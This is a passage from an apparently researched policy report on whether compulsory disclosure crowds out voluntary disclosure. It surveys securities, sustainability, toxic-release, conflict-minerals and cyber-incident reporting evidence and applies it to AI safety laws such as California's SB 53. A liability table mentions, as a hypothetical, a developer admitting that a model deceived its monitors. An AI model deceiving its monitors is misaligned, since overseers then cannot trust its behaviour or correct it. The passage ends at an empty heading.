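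The same researchers found that more companies gave guidance on future earnings or sales after the duty began. This conflicts with the Cato Institute's (2020) concern that compulsory quarterly reports in the United States may crowd out other relevant information. However, the British duty was lighter than the American one, and a company that writes a short descriptive statement has more capacity left for voluntary disclosure than one that prepares full accounts.

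The United States may soon run a larger version of this experiment. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting listed companies file one half-yearly report in place of their quarterly ones, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Companies that chose this could still volunteer first- and third-quarter results, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*. As of 8 August, 99.5 percent of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the plan, according to a count by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

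The SEC's plan to let companies report semi-annually instead of quarterly was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented the views of a group of Wharton professors who think the proposal overstates the benefits of less frequent reporting and understates the harms. If the SEC adopts it, researchers will be able to see how many companies keep publishing quarterly results by choice. Comparing those companies with the ones that switch will be difficult, because each company will decide whether to switch, and those with disappointing results may be the most eager to do so.

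Voluntary disclosures also need to reach everyone. *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that investors depend less on mandatory quarterly filings than on companies releasing voluntary information broadly and fairly. The SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") already restricts companies from giving important information only to favored investors. SB 53 has no equivalent for safety information. A developer could stop publishing its detailed test results and share them privately with large customers, and the public would have no right to see them.

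### What separates the two groups of results

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in how much the required information overlaps with what companies volunteer, whether an independent party checks it, and whether the companies that reacted were themselves subject to the mandate.

| Evidence | What the required disclosure left open | Independent check | Companies that reacted | Voluntary disclosure |
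|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noh and colleagues, 8-K filings | Little, once investors knew of the event | No audit | Covered | Fell |
| Breuer and colleagues, German accounts | Little, where neighboring companies were alike | Audit for medium-sized and large companies | Exempt or lightly covered | Fell |
| Li and Yang, accounting standards | Future profit | Audit | Covered | Rose |
| Bischof and Daske, bank stress tests | Holdings after the test date | Supervisors | Covered | Rose |
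| Kays, Australian tax data | The reasons behind the figures | Tax office published the figures | Covered | Rose |

The effect on voluntary disclosure seems to depend most on how much it overlaps with what is required. Companies volunteered less when readers could already get the same information from the required disclosures. They volunteered more when those disclosures left readers with a new question, such as why a company paid no tax or what a bank currently held. Two disclosures on the same subject are not necessarily substitutes, as the tax-rate forecasts and the bank figures show.

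An audit can make a company's own forecasts more believable, because investors can compare them with the audited results. It does not make other companies' forecasts more believable, and it may even give those companies more reason to stay silent by making the audited accounts more reliable. This could explain why audited reports were associated with more voluntary disclosure in the studies of forecasts but with less among small German companies.

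As the costly-disclosure model also suggests, the risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires could displace the detailed results that some developers volunteer, because the two overlap heavily. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so it also resembles the 8-K rules more than the rules for audited accounts. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could confirm that a developer ran the tests its framework promised, which might make its voluntary statements about testing more credible. They would add less credibility to a claim that the model is safe, because the auditor doesn't have to judge its safety.

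Surprising results could be an exception. If a required summary showed that a model had come close to a danger threshold, the developer might volunteer an explanation, much as Australian companies explained their tax bills.

The German evidence is a reason to worry about disclosure by developers below the revenue threshold, but it may not fully apply to them. Two bakeries in one town face the same customers and costs, while two AI models with similar capabilities can have very different safeguards. If a large developer reported that models of a certain size can help with cyberattacks, readers would learn something about a smaller rival's model of that size, but almost nothing about whether the rival had trained it to refuse. Smaller developers therefore have more room to stay silent about capabilities than about safeguards. They could stay silent about safeguards too if outside evaluators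 and journalists, like the credit bureau, stopped asking them for information because the largest companies' reports are easier to obtain.

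## What happened when environmental and sustainability reporting became compulsory?

Environmental and sustainability reports resemble AI safety reports more closely than company accounts do. Bad accounts mainly hurt investors, who chose to put money into the company, while pollution or a dangerous AI model can harm people who have no dealings with the company responsible. Accountants have long agreed on how to measure profit, but there is no agreed way to measure a company's effect on human rights or the risk from an AI model. Many companies also published environmental information voluntarily before governments required it.

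A reporting duty can change how much information companies publish, how good that information is, and how companies behave, such as how much they pollute. One can change without the others. For example, a factory might cut its emissions because of a new reporting law while its owner publishes nothing beyond the required figure. Only the quantity and quality of information are directly relevant to crowding out, but much of the best research measures behavior.

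### Mandates in four countries

Ioannou and Serafeim (2011), in *The Consequences of Mandatory Corporate Sustainability Reporting*, studied rules in China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa that required companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters. They matched the affected companies with similar ones without such a rule and compared how disclosure changed in the two groups. If, say, disclosure scores rose by 12 points among affected companies and by 5 among their matches, the estimated effect of the rule would be 7 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of trends that both groups share, such as investors' growing interest in sustainability.

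Disclosure rose significantly more among the affected companies. They also became more likely to go beyond the legal requirements by paying an outside firm to check their reports, which accountants call assurance, and by following published reporting guidelines, which make companies easier to compare. So the mandates seem to have raised the quality of disclosure as well as the quantity.

Assurance is the more impressive of the two results, because it costs money and exposes mistakes. Adopting guidelines may have been the easiest way to comply for a company that had to write its first report. But assurance was not entirely voluntary in South Africa, where the King III corporate governance code recommended it and the Johannesburg stock exchange expected listed companies to follow the code or explain why they had not.

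The comparison group makes this study more credible than a simple count of reports before and after the mandates. But it cannot separate the effects of the mandates from those of other changes that affected only the countries with mandates. China's government, for instance, was pressing companies in several ways at once to show social responsibility.

Chen, Hung and Wang studied the Chinese rule in *The Effect of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Firm Profitability and Social Externalities* (2018). The rule did not require companies to spend anything on corporate social responsibility (CSR), yet the profits of affected companies fell, as did industrial water pollution and sulfur dioxide emissions in the cities where the rule had the most impact. However, Grewal points out in *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting* that the study left out companies that had already reported voluntarily,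 which seem to have made up 35 to 50 percent of those affected. These are the companies whose voluntary disclosure a mandate could crowd out.

### The EU's 2014 directive

In 2014 the European Union passed a directive requiring large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on the environment, their staff, human rights and corruption. The duty began with the 2017 financial year. Companies could choose their own reporting standard, and a company with no policy on a topic could say so and explain why. Auditors had to confirm only that the company had supplied a report, unless national law required more.

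The directive's approach is close to that of California's SB 53, which prescribes topics and lets the company decide what to say about them. The starting point was also similar, since 67 percent of the companies the directive covered were already publishing such information, according to Grewal.

Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, compared companies covered by the directive with American companies. They found that the covered companies increased their CSR activities, starting before the directive took effect. The increase was concentrated among companies that had previously reported little and done little, apparently because they wanted to have something to show in their first compulsory report.

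Because of the early start, a researcher who took 2016 as the last year before the mandate would have missed part of its effect. Anticipation of SB 53 creates the same problem for studying AI developers. The American comparison also has a weakness, since climate policy in Europe and the United States diverged in these years, and European companies might have done more even without a reporting duty.

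Research on the content of the reports is less encouraging. Companies published more after the directive, but its flexibility and lack of enforcement made it ineffective among companies that had little reason of their own to disclose anything meaningful. The Alliance for Corporate Transparency, a group of civil-society organizations, examined the reports of 1,000 companies in 2019. Most described their policies, but far fewer gave specific targets or results. The study looked at one point in time and had no comparison group, so it shows that many reports were vague after two years of compulsory reporting, but not whether they had become vaguer. When the European Commission proposed a stricter law in 2021, it concluded that many reports omitted information readers considered important and that readers often could not tell whether to trust the rest.

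Specific requirements seem to have done better. A 2013 British rule required listed companies to cover particular sustainability topics in their annual reports. The 350 largest increased both the required figures they reported and their text on these topics, relative to similar American companies. Longer text may be padding, but readers gain from a required figure that was missing before.

### Greenhouse gases and the voluntary CDP questionnaire

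Climate reporting allows a more direct test, because a large voluntary system, CDP, existed before most of the laws and still operates alongside them. CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project) is a nonprofit that sends companies a questionnaire on behalf of investors. It asks about climate strategy and the risks and opportunities the company sees, as well as emissions. If mandates crowd out voluntary disclosure, companies should have stopped answering the questionnaire, or answered it less fully, once the law required them to report emissions.

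Britain required listed companies to publish their own emissions and those from the energy they bought for financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. Companies also had to publish a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. Jiang and Tang (2023), in *Mandatory carbon reporting, voluntary carbon disclosure and ESG performance*, compared 451 British companies with companies in 15 EU countries that had no such rule. After the rule took effect, the quantity and quality of voluntary carbon disclosure increased more in Britain than in the other countries.

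The increase in voluntary disclosure was especially strong among companies with good environmental, social and governance records. This is consistent with better companies looking for new ways to stand out once everyone must publish the basic figure. The increase was also larger in carbon-intensive industries, where companies had large totals to explain, much like the Australian companies that volunteered information after the tax office published their tax bills.

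Lower costs may also have played a part. A company that has measured its emissions for its annual report has already done much of the work needed to answer CDP's emissions questions. The British results therefore fit the version of the costly-disclosure model in which a mandate makes voluntary disclosure cheaper.

Over the longer term, CDP kept growing as governments added rules. Hale, Lecavalier and colleagues (2026) report in *A “Conveyor Belt” From International Standards to Domestic Regulation?* that more than 23,000 entities disclosed through CDP in 2025. By then, France, the United Kingdom, the European Union and many other jurisdictions had made some climate disclosure compulsory.

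Janzwood and Elliott (2021), in *Public Interventions and Private Governance Responses in Corporate Carbon Risk Disclosure*, argue that government rules can "crowd-in" companies to a voluntary system. From interviews and a detailed reconstruction of events, they conclude that the effect depends on how well the organization running the system can adapt to the rules or influence them. *Rethinking complementarity* (2024) sets out the conditions more fully, using the EU directive and an international task force on climate disclosure as cases. The work of complying with the law has to overlap with the work of complying with the voluntary system, and companies must still gain as much as before from taking part voluntarily. Once reporting becomes normal, each new participant makes it harder for the others to stay out.

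This evidence is weaker than Jiang and Tang's because it has no comparison group. Demand for climate data was growing anyway. Hale and colleagues report that more than 600 financial institutions with over $127 trillion in assets now request data through CDP. Participation might have grown at least as fast without any laws.

AI developers also have no voluntary disclosure system backed by a large group of investors. In 2025, most companies declined to write a report for the closest equivalent, the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

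### What early volunteers did after the law

Grewal compared 150 British companies that had already been publishing their emissions voluntarily with 281 foreign companies that also did so but faced no mandate. After the British rule, the British companies cut their emissions by 11.8 percent relative to the foreign ones, even though the rule should have made the least difference to companies that already disclosed.

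Grewal excluded every company that had changed how it measured emissions or which operations it counted, because such changes could have produced the same result. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, and a comparison with private British companies, which the rule did not cover, led to similar conclusions. These checks make the study one of the stronger ones on how a mandate affects companies that already disclosed voluntarily, although it concerns their behavior rather than their disclosure.

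Grewal argues that companies that already published their emissions reacted to a law requiring them to do so because it also revealed other companies' emissions. Of the 565 listed companies covered, 332 had previously published no emissions data or too little for the study to use. A retailer that ranked second among the five that volunteered their figures, for example, might rank twelfth once fifteen more had to report. Companies whose rank worsened in this way made larger cuts afterward. So did companies in high-emitting industries, which had the most to lose from a future carbon tax. A disclosure law can therefore strengthen companies' wish to forestall further regulation, as the earlier research on toxic chemicals also suggested.

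Companies that disclosed voluntarily do not seem to have lost much when disclosure became compulsory and they no longer stood out. *Carbon disclosure, greenhouse gas emissions and market value of FTSE 350 firms* (2024) found that the rule raised the market value of large British companies that had already disclosed voluntarily and lowered that of companies that had not. If early disclosure had been valuable only because it set a company apart, the early disclosers should have lost value when everyone had to disclose. Perhaps investors took the new figures as confirmation that these companies were better prepared.

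American studies also find changes in behavior. Since 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, which it then publishes. Tomar (2023) found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9 percent after publication, apparently because managers could compare their plants with others.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* found a similar 7 percent fall in emission rates at power plants subject to the program. But some companies also own smaller plants that are exempt from reporting, and the researchers found signs that these companies were exploiting the exemption. The reduction disappeared at the level of the whole company. A published figure that covers only part of a company's activity can therefore improve while the total stays the same. SB 53 likewise requires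 no public report for a model used only inside the company.

The design of a program may matter more than whether it is compulsory. Matisoff (2011), in *Which Type of Sunlight is the Best Disinfectant?*, compared American power plants whose owners took part in CDP, a voluntary program, with matched plants whose owners did not. He also compared plants subject to state reporting laws with matched plants that were not. CDP participation was associated with lower emissions per unit of electricity. State mandates made no difference, and neither program reduced total emissions. CDP kept a searchable database and asked owners about strategy, while readers had to get the state data from energy offices, and it was sometimes incomplete. But owners who joined CDP may already have been planning to improve, and matching on visible characteristics cannot rule this out.

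| Study | Comparison group | Quantity or quality of disclosure | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannou and Serafeim | Matched companies without a mandate | Both rose | Not the focus |
| Fiechter and colleagues | American companies | Not the focus | More CSR activity |
| Jiang and Tang | Companies in 15 EU countries | Both rose | Not the focus |
| Grewal | Voluntary disclosers abroad | Samples limited to companies that kept disclosing | Emissions fell 11.8% |
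| *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* | Power plants outside the program | Not the focus | Emission rates fell 7% at covered plants, with no fall company-wide |
| Matisoff | Matched power plants | Not the focus | No effect from state mandates |

None of the studies with a credible comparison group found that a sustainability mandate reduced voluntary disclosure among the companies it covered. But only three of them measured disclosure, and the study of the 2013 British rule on sustainability topics counted only the disclosures the rule required. All three results are for covered companies, so they don't show whether sustainability mandates also cause the kind of spillover that led exempt companies in Germany to disclose less.

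### Toxic releases and public rankings

The US Toxics Release Inventory shows how requiring companies to disclose one figure can create pressure to disclose more. Congress created it in 1986, less than two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release every year, but the law set no limit on those releases. When the EPA published the first figures in 1989, anyone could add them up by company and see which companies released the most.

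Journalists and campaigners did that. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures first came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies whose share prices fell the most later cut their releases more than others in their industries.

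The rankings worked because every factory reported in the same unit. They also gave companies a reason to say more than the law required. Dennis Patten found in *The Relation between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure* (2002) that companies with larger toxic releases for their size wrote more about the environment in their annual reports, presumably to defend themselves. But Clarkson, Li, Richardson and Vasvari counted mainly hard information that a poor performer could not easily imitate, and found in *Revisiting the Relation between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure* (2008) that cleaner companies volunteered more of it.

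The two results can both be true. Heavily polluting companies may publish general reassurance while clean ones publish figures. In either case, readers can judge what a company volunteers against the inventory. But the researchers compared companies with one another after the law existed, so they could not tell how much the same companies would have disclosed without it.

Pressure also led to more compulsory reporting. In 1990, Congress required companies to report on recycling and waste prevention, and the EPA later added hundreds of chemicals and extended the rules to industries such as mining and electric power. Companies deciding what to disclose voluntarily therefore had reason to expect more reporting requirements.

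Evidence on the inventory's effect on pollution is mixed. Matisoff's review cites some studies that found it ineffective and others that credit the improvements to different regulations or to the character of local communities. No national figures from before the law exist for comparison, and companies estimate many of their own releases. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton reported in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) that air monitors did not always confirm the large reductions that factories claimed.

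No law yet requires AI developers to report safety in a common unit, comparable to pounds of a listed chemical. Under SB 53, each large developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so journalists cannot use the risk summaries to rank companies. The state laws may reveal which developers have failed to publish, but they put much less pressure on developers that publish weak disclosures.

### Conflict minerals and reports that say little

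Armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have financed themselves by taxing or seizing tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. In 2010 the US Congress ordered listed companies that need these metals in their products to investigate where the metals came from. Companies filed the first reports with the SEC in 2014. A company with reason to think its metals might come from Congo or a neighboring country had to describe how it had traced them.

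The rule immediately drew filings from more than 1,300 companies, but the filings revealed little. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, estimated in 2015 that 67 percent of the companies could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. None could say whether the minerals had financed armed groups there, the question that had led Congress to act. Yong Kim and Gerald Davis, in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability* (2016), classified the filings differently and found that almost 80 percent of companies admitted they could not identify the country of origin, while only 1 percent could confidently certify their products as free of conflict minerals.

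Some companies really did not know where their metals came from. An electronics company may buy parts from hundreds of suppliers, and smelters mix metal from many mines. Kim and Davis found that companies with large and widely dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare themselves conflict-free. A company's truthful statement that it does not know can be useful to readers, especially if it had previously implied that it did.

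But companies also did less than the rule required. In *Digging for Transparency* (2015), Amnesty International and Global Witness examined 100 of the first reports and concluded that 79 failed to meet the minimum requirements. Both organizations campaign on this subject and may have read the requirements strictly. There is also no comparison group, and few companies had published anything similar before, so the reports are evidence that companies wrote boilerplate under a mandate, but not that the mandate displaced better disclosure.

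The rule also made it expensive for companies to report good news. After a federal appeals court struck down part of it in 2014, the SEC's staff said that a company would need an independent audit only if it chose to describe a product as "DRC conflict free". A company that had successfully traced its metals could avoid paying for an audit by not saying so, and very few made the claim. An AI law that required audits only of companies that claim their models are safe would discourage such claims in the same way. Illinois avoids this by requiring an audit of every large frontier developer, whatever it claims.

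### Who kept reporting when the EU narrowed its rules

The EU replaced its 2014 directive with the stricter Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) in 2022. The new law introduced common reporting standards and compulsory assurance, and would have extended the reporting duty from about 11,700 companies to about 50,000. The largest companies started with the 2024 financial year, and the others were to follow in later waves. But in February 2026 the EU adopted the Omnibus, a package of amendments that limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover.

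The amendments cut the number of companies covered by more than 80 percent, according to EY (2026), while ESG Dive cites a law firm's estimate of 90 percent. They also ease the requirements for companies still covered. They rule out any future move to a stricter form of assurance, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

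Most of the exempted companies had never begun compulsory reporting, because their first deadlines had not arrived. But they may have prepared by collecting data and hiring staff. If they now publish anyway, the expectation of a mandate will have led to some voluntary disclosure.

In a survey reported by osapiens (2026), 90 percent of companies excluded from the CSRD said they intend to maintain or expand their sustainability reporting. That figure is based on only about 97 companies. According to ESG Post's *9 in 10 European companies outside CSRD still plan sustainability reporting*, the survey covered 403 senior decision-makers, and about 24 percent of their companies expected to fall outside the rules.

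There are stronger reasons for caution than the sample size. osapiens sells reporting software, so it benefits if companies believe that others are still reporting. The survey included only companies with more than 1,000 employees, but many of the companies no longer required to report are smaller and have less money for voluntary reports. It ran in December 2025 and January 2026, when companies could say they planned to report without committing any money. ESG Today's *90% of Companies No Longer in CSRD Scope Plan to Maintain, Expand* adds that 84 percent of respondents expected lighter scrutiny to eventually reduce the staff and money for sustainability reporting. A company could therefore keep reporting as planned but include less in its report each year.

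Reports already published give firmer evidence, though mostly about the largest companies. EY's *CSRD Barometer 2026* assessed 196 reports for the 2025 financial year. By then 22 countries in the European Economic Area had made the new standards compulsory. Elsewhere the national law was late, but EY found that voluntary use of the standards was still widespread. Many companies also paid for assurance when they didn't have to. On average the reports were shorter than a year earlier but contained deeper and more consistent data, so the shorter length did not mean weaker disclosure. EY doesn't say how many companies reported voluntarily, and those in countries with late laws may have expected that they would soon have to report.

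EFRAG (2026), the body that drafts the EU's standards, analyzed a larger set of 905 assured reports for 2025. The share that disclosed a plan for moving to a low-carbon economy rose from 55 to 69 percent, according to BDO's *EFRAG publishes 2026 ESRS reporting benchmark report* (2026). As with the average score of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, some of the increase could come from a change in which companies report, for example if those without a plan were the first to stop. A sample of published reports also can't show how many companies have stopped reporting.

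California has produced a smaller test of the same kind with its climate-risk law, SB 261, which requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue that do business in the state to report on their financial risks from climate change. Litigation has paused enforcement, but companies published 154 reports anyway, according to the Governance & Accountability Institute's *Going After the Gatekeepers* (2026). The Institute, a consultancy that helps companies with such reports, treats them as voluntary. But the law covers thousands of companies, so most did not publish one, and some that did may only have been preparing in case enforcement resumes. The reports also tended to describe climate risks without estimating their cost to the business.

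The next two years of reports should provide a better test of the EU's change. According to EY, each member state may exempt companies from reporting for the 2025 and 2026 financial years if they had already begun reporting but now fall below the thresholds. If some governments grant the exemption and others do not, researchers will be able to compare similar companies with and without a duty to report. These companies have already built the systems and published at least one compulsory report, so any that stop will do so despite the relatively low cost of continuing.

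## Does legal liability for published statements make companies say less?

SB 53 penalizes large frontier developers that break their own frameworks or make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that says less has fewer promises to break and fewer claims that could turn out to be wrong. If companies respond by becoming vaguer, the law's penalties could themselves crowd out voluntary transparency.

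### How a sentence becomes a legal risk

Suppose a developer's safety team wants its framework to say, "We will run a full cyberattack test before every release." The company plans ten releases next year. Its lawyers see a 5 percent chance of a mistake each time, for example because someone changes the model late and nobody repeats the test. They also expect the attorney general to penalize one breach in five, at the maximum of $1 million. The expected cost of the sentence is:

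10 × 0.05 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 a year

The company should keep the sentence if the trust it earns is worth more than the promise costs. Otherwise, the lawyers might replace "before every release" with "where appropriate", which is much harder to breach. Under the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill, the same promise would have cost $1 million a year.

The risk depends on what kind of statement the company makes:

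| What the company writes | When it violates SB 53 | Does the good-faith exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A promise in its framework to run a test | When the company skips the test | No |
| A claim that its safeguards work | When the claim is materially false or misleading | Yes, if the claim was also reasonable |
| An admission that a model deceived its monitors | Only if the admission is itself materially false or misleading | Yes, if the admission was also reasonable |
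| Nothing about a subject the law covers | When the required content is missing | No |

The exception applies only if a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. A manager who sincerely believed that a safeguard worked, but never looked at the test results, might meet only the good-faith requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presents the exception as a limit on what counts as a false or misleading statement, so it doesn't protect a company that breaks its framework through an honest mistake. This gives companies more reason to be vague about what they will do than about what they have found.

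The ban on misleading statements also applies to interviews, blog posts and the voluntary parts of a system card, so companies can avoid legal risk there by staying silent, though they can't avoid it by omitting required subjects. But a penalty for lying also makes honest statements more believable, which gives careful companies more reason to publish them.

### Limits on the risk

The maximum penalty is small for the largest developers. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million every 26 minutes. Several violations could bring a larger total penalty, but the law does not specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or many.

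A person harmed by a model cannot sue under SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* warns that relying on the attorney general alone to enforce the law could create a bottleneck, because the office also enforces consumer, antitrust, environmental and civil rights law.

The state may still hear about violations from employees, who may have seen the test logs that would prove them. SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has violated its framework or misled the public about it, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

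A company may still worry more about the investigation than the penalty. A lawsuit can bring years of legal fees, bad publicity and the release of internal emails, and a low maximum penalty does not limit any of these.

### Forecasts after the 1995 safe harbor

American securities law offers a long record of how companies respond to this kind of risk. In the early 1990s, companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a profit forecast proved too optimistic. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor that protects certain statements from liability. In private lawsuits, it protects a forecast if the company identifies it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the shareholders cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. It does not apply when the SEC sues.

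Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied more than 500 computer and pharmaceutical companies in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001). In the year after the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 limited companies' liability for forecasts, more of them issued sales and profit forecasts, and they issued more forecasts on average. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had been holding them back. A booming stock market could also have encouraged forecasts, though it less easily explains why the increase was larger among these companies.

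A comparison with Canada, where shareholders sued less often, also suggests that liability makes companies say less. Stephen Baginski, John Hassell and Michael Kimbrough found in *The Effect of Legal Environment on Voluntary Disclosure* (2002) that Canadian managers issued forecasts more often than American managers, and that the Canadian forecasts were more precise and longer-term.

Being sued also seems to make companies disclose less. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk examined more than 800 shareholder lawsuits over disclosure, all filed after the safe harbor was in place. The companies tended to provide less information afterward. But lawsuits often follow a collapse in the share price, so some companies may have said less because their prospects had become less certain.

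But the threat of lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei, 2019) compares companies affected by three legal changes with companies that were not. It reports that managers issued fewer forecasts when the risk of lawsuits fell and more when it rose. The effect was concentrated in companies whose forecasts contained bad news. Shareholders also sue companies that conceal bad news, so an early warning can protect a company, and the company has less reason to give one when the risk of lawsuits falls.

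SB 53 creates little pressure of this second kind. A developer faces no penalty under the law for declining to volunteer its detailed test results, but it risks one if it publishes them and they mislead. Securities law can have the same imbalance. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the SEC's main antifraud rule, even when the company had a duty to disclose. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A developer that publishes only its favorable results might face a similar claim under SB 53, and could avoid it by publishing all the results or none.

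### Warnings that protect the company

The safe harbor gives companies a reason to publish warnings, but not necessarily useful ones. A company could list every danger it can think of, from earthquakes to new competitors, and repeat the list each year. Courts have sometimes rejected such boilerplate. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court let a suit proceed against a medical company whose warnings might have left out the most important risks it faced at the time.

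Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) compares these warnings before and after the SEC made them compulsory in annual reports in 2005. It found that, while the warnings were voluntary, companies at high risk of lawsuits listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies at lower risk. The lower-risk companies caught up after the requirement. Investors also learned more about how risky each company was from the high-risk companies' warnings, but only while the warnings were voluntary. So legal risk can lead companies to write better documents when specific wording gives them legal protection, and a mandate can make that effort less visible.

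Annual reports nevertheless became much longer and more repetitive. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence report in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Risk warnings were one of three subjects that accounted for almost all of the growth. New accounting and SEC requirements explain much of it, so fear of lawsuits was not the only cause.

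Specific warnings are more useful to investors. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found that investors reacted more strongly to warnings that contained more details such as names, places, dates and amounts. Researchers could likewise count such details in system cards to look for dilution.

### Cyber incidents in the wrong category

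In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule took effect for most companies on 18 December 2023. Companies report material incidents under Item 1.05 and can volunteer other news under Item 8.01.

Many companies used the mandatory item, Item 1.05, when they did not have to. In January 2024, Microsoft reported under it that state-backed hackers had broken into the email accounts of some senior leaders. Microsoft said the attack had not had a material impact on its operations and that it had not yet decided whether one was likely. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar report that month. By May, around 20 companies had used the item, and few had described a material impact.

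On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who led the SEC's corporate finance division, encouraged companies to use Item 1.05 only for cybersecurity incidents they had found to be material. He asked them to report other incidents under Item 8.01, which is voluntary, because mixing the two could confuse investors. He added that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports. Afterward most companies that reported an incident used Item 8.01. In late 2024 the law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 filings by 48 companies since the rule took effect, including later updates. Fewer than a tenth described a material impact.

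Fear of liability probably explains some of the early filings. A company that reported an unimportant incident risked some embarrassment, while one that failed to report an important incident on time risked an SEC investigation. Because the legal risk came from staying silent, it led companies to say more. Some companies had also reported cyber incidents voluntarily before the rule, so not every filing was a response to it. A count of mandatory filings before and after May 2024 would suggest that companies had become more secretive, when many had only started filing under a different category.

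SB 53 has a similar imbalance for critical safety incidents, since a large developer can be penalized for failing to report one. A developer unsure whether an incident qualifies can file a report and amend it after learning more. These reports are confidential, however, so cautious filing would inform officials but not the public.

### SolarWinds and the cost of being specific

In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in a software update from SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers downloaded it, including US government agencies. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Much of the case concerned a security statement on the company's website, in which SolarWinds claimed to use strong passwords and limit employees' access to sensitive systems. According to the SEC, internal documents showed otherwise.

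In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let the fraud claims based on the company's security statement continue. He dismissed the claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery, meaning praise too general for investors to rely on. He also found the company's formal risk warnings adequate. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the security statement was fraudulent.

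The 2024 ruling gives lawyers a reason to prefer "we take security seriously" to a list of controls. The same reason applies to an AI developer choosing between calling its safeguards "robust" and stating what they block. But SolarWinds got into trouble because its specific claims were allegedly untrue. A company with accurate records could avoid that problem by checking its claims before publishing.

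Companies can also be penalized for vague language. In October 2024 Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, which were all affected by the SolarWinds attack, agreed to pay the SEC penalties ranging from $990,000 to $4 million. The SEC found, for example, that Unisys had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew hackers had already broken in. Two of the five commissioners dissented, warning that companies would respond by filling their reports with unimportant details.

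### The year-2000 safe harbor

In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, and nobody knew how many would fail when 1999 became 2000. Hospitals and banks needed to ask their suppliers whether the equipment would work. Lawyers often advised suppliers to say as little as possible, because a wrong answer could bring a lawsuit.

In October 1998, Congress addressed the concern that liability discourages disclosure by passing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. Anyone suing over an inaccurate statement about year-2000 problems had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, intended to mislead, or was reckless. If a company labeled a statement as a readiness disclosure, its opponents in court generally could not use the statement to prove that its products were defective. The act also eased antitrust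 rules so that competitors could share information.

This protection is broader than SB 53's. The 1998 act protected honest statements that were careless but not reckless, while SB 53 protects an honest statement only if it was also reasonable. SB 53 also doesn't stop opponents from using an accurate admission as evidence in a different lawsuit.

The act's effect on candor is hard to measure. Companies shared much more information in 1999, but the deadline was approaching and customers were demanding answers, so they would have shared more anyway. The act applied nationwide, so there was no comparison group of similar American companies without its protection. It also dealt with a problem that had a fixed end date and that almost every company wanted to solve, whereas AI developers compete over the methods they would be sharing.

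### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

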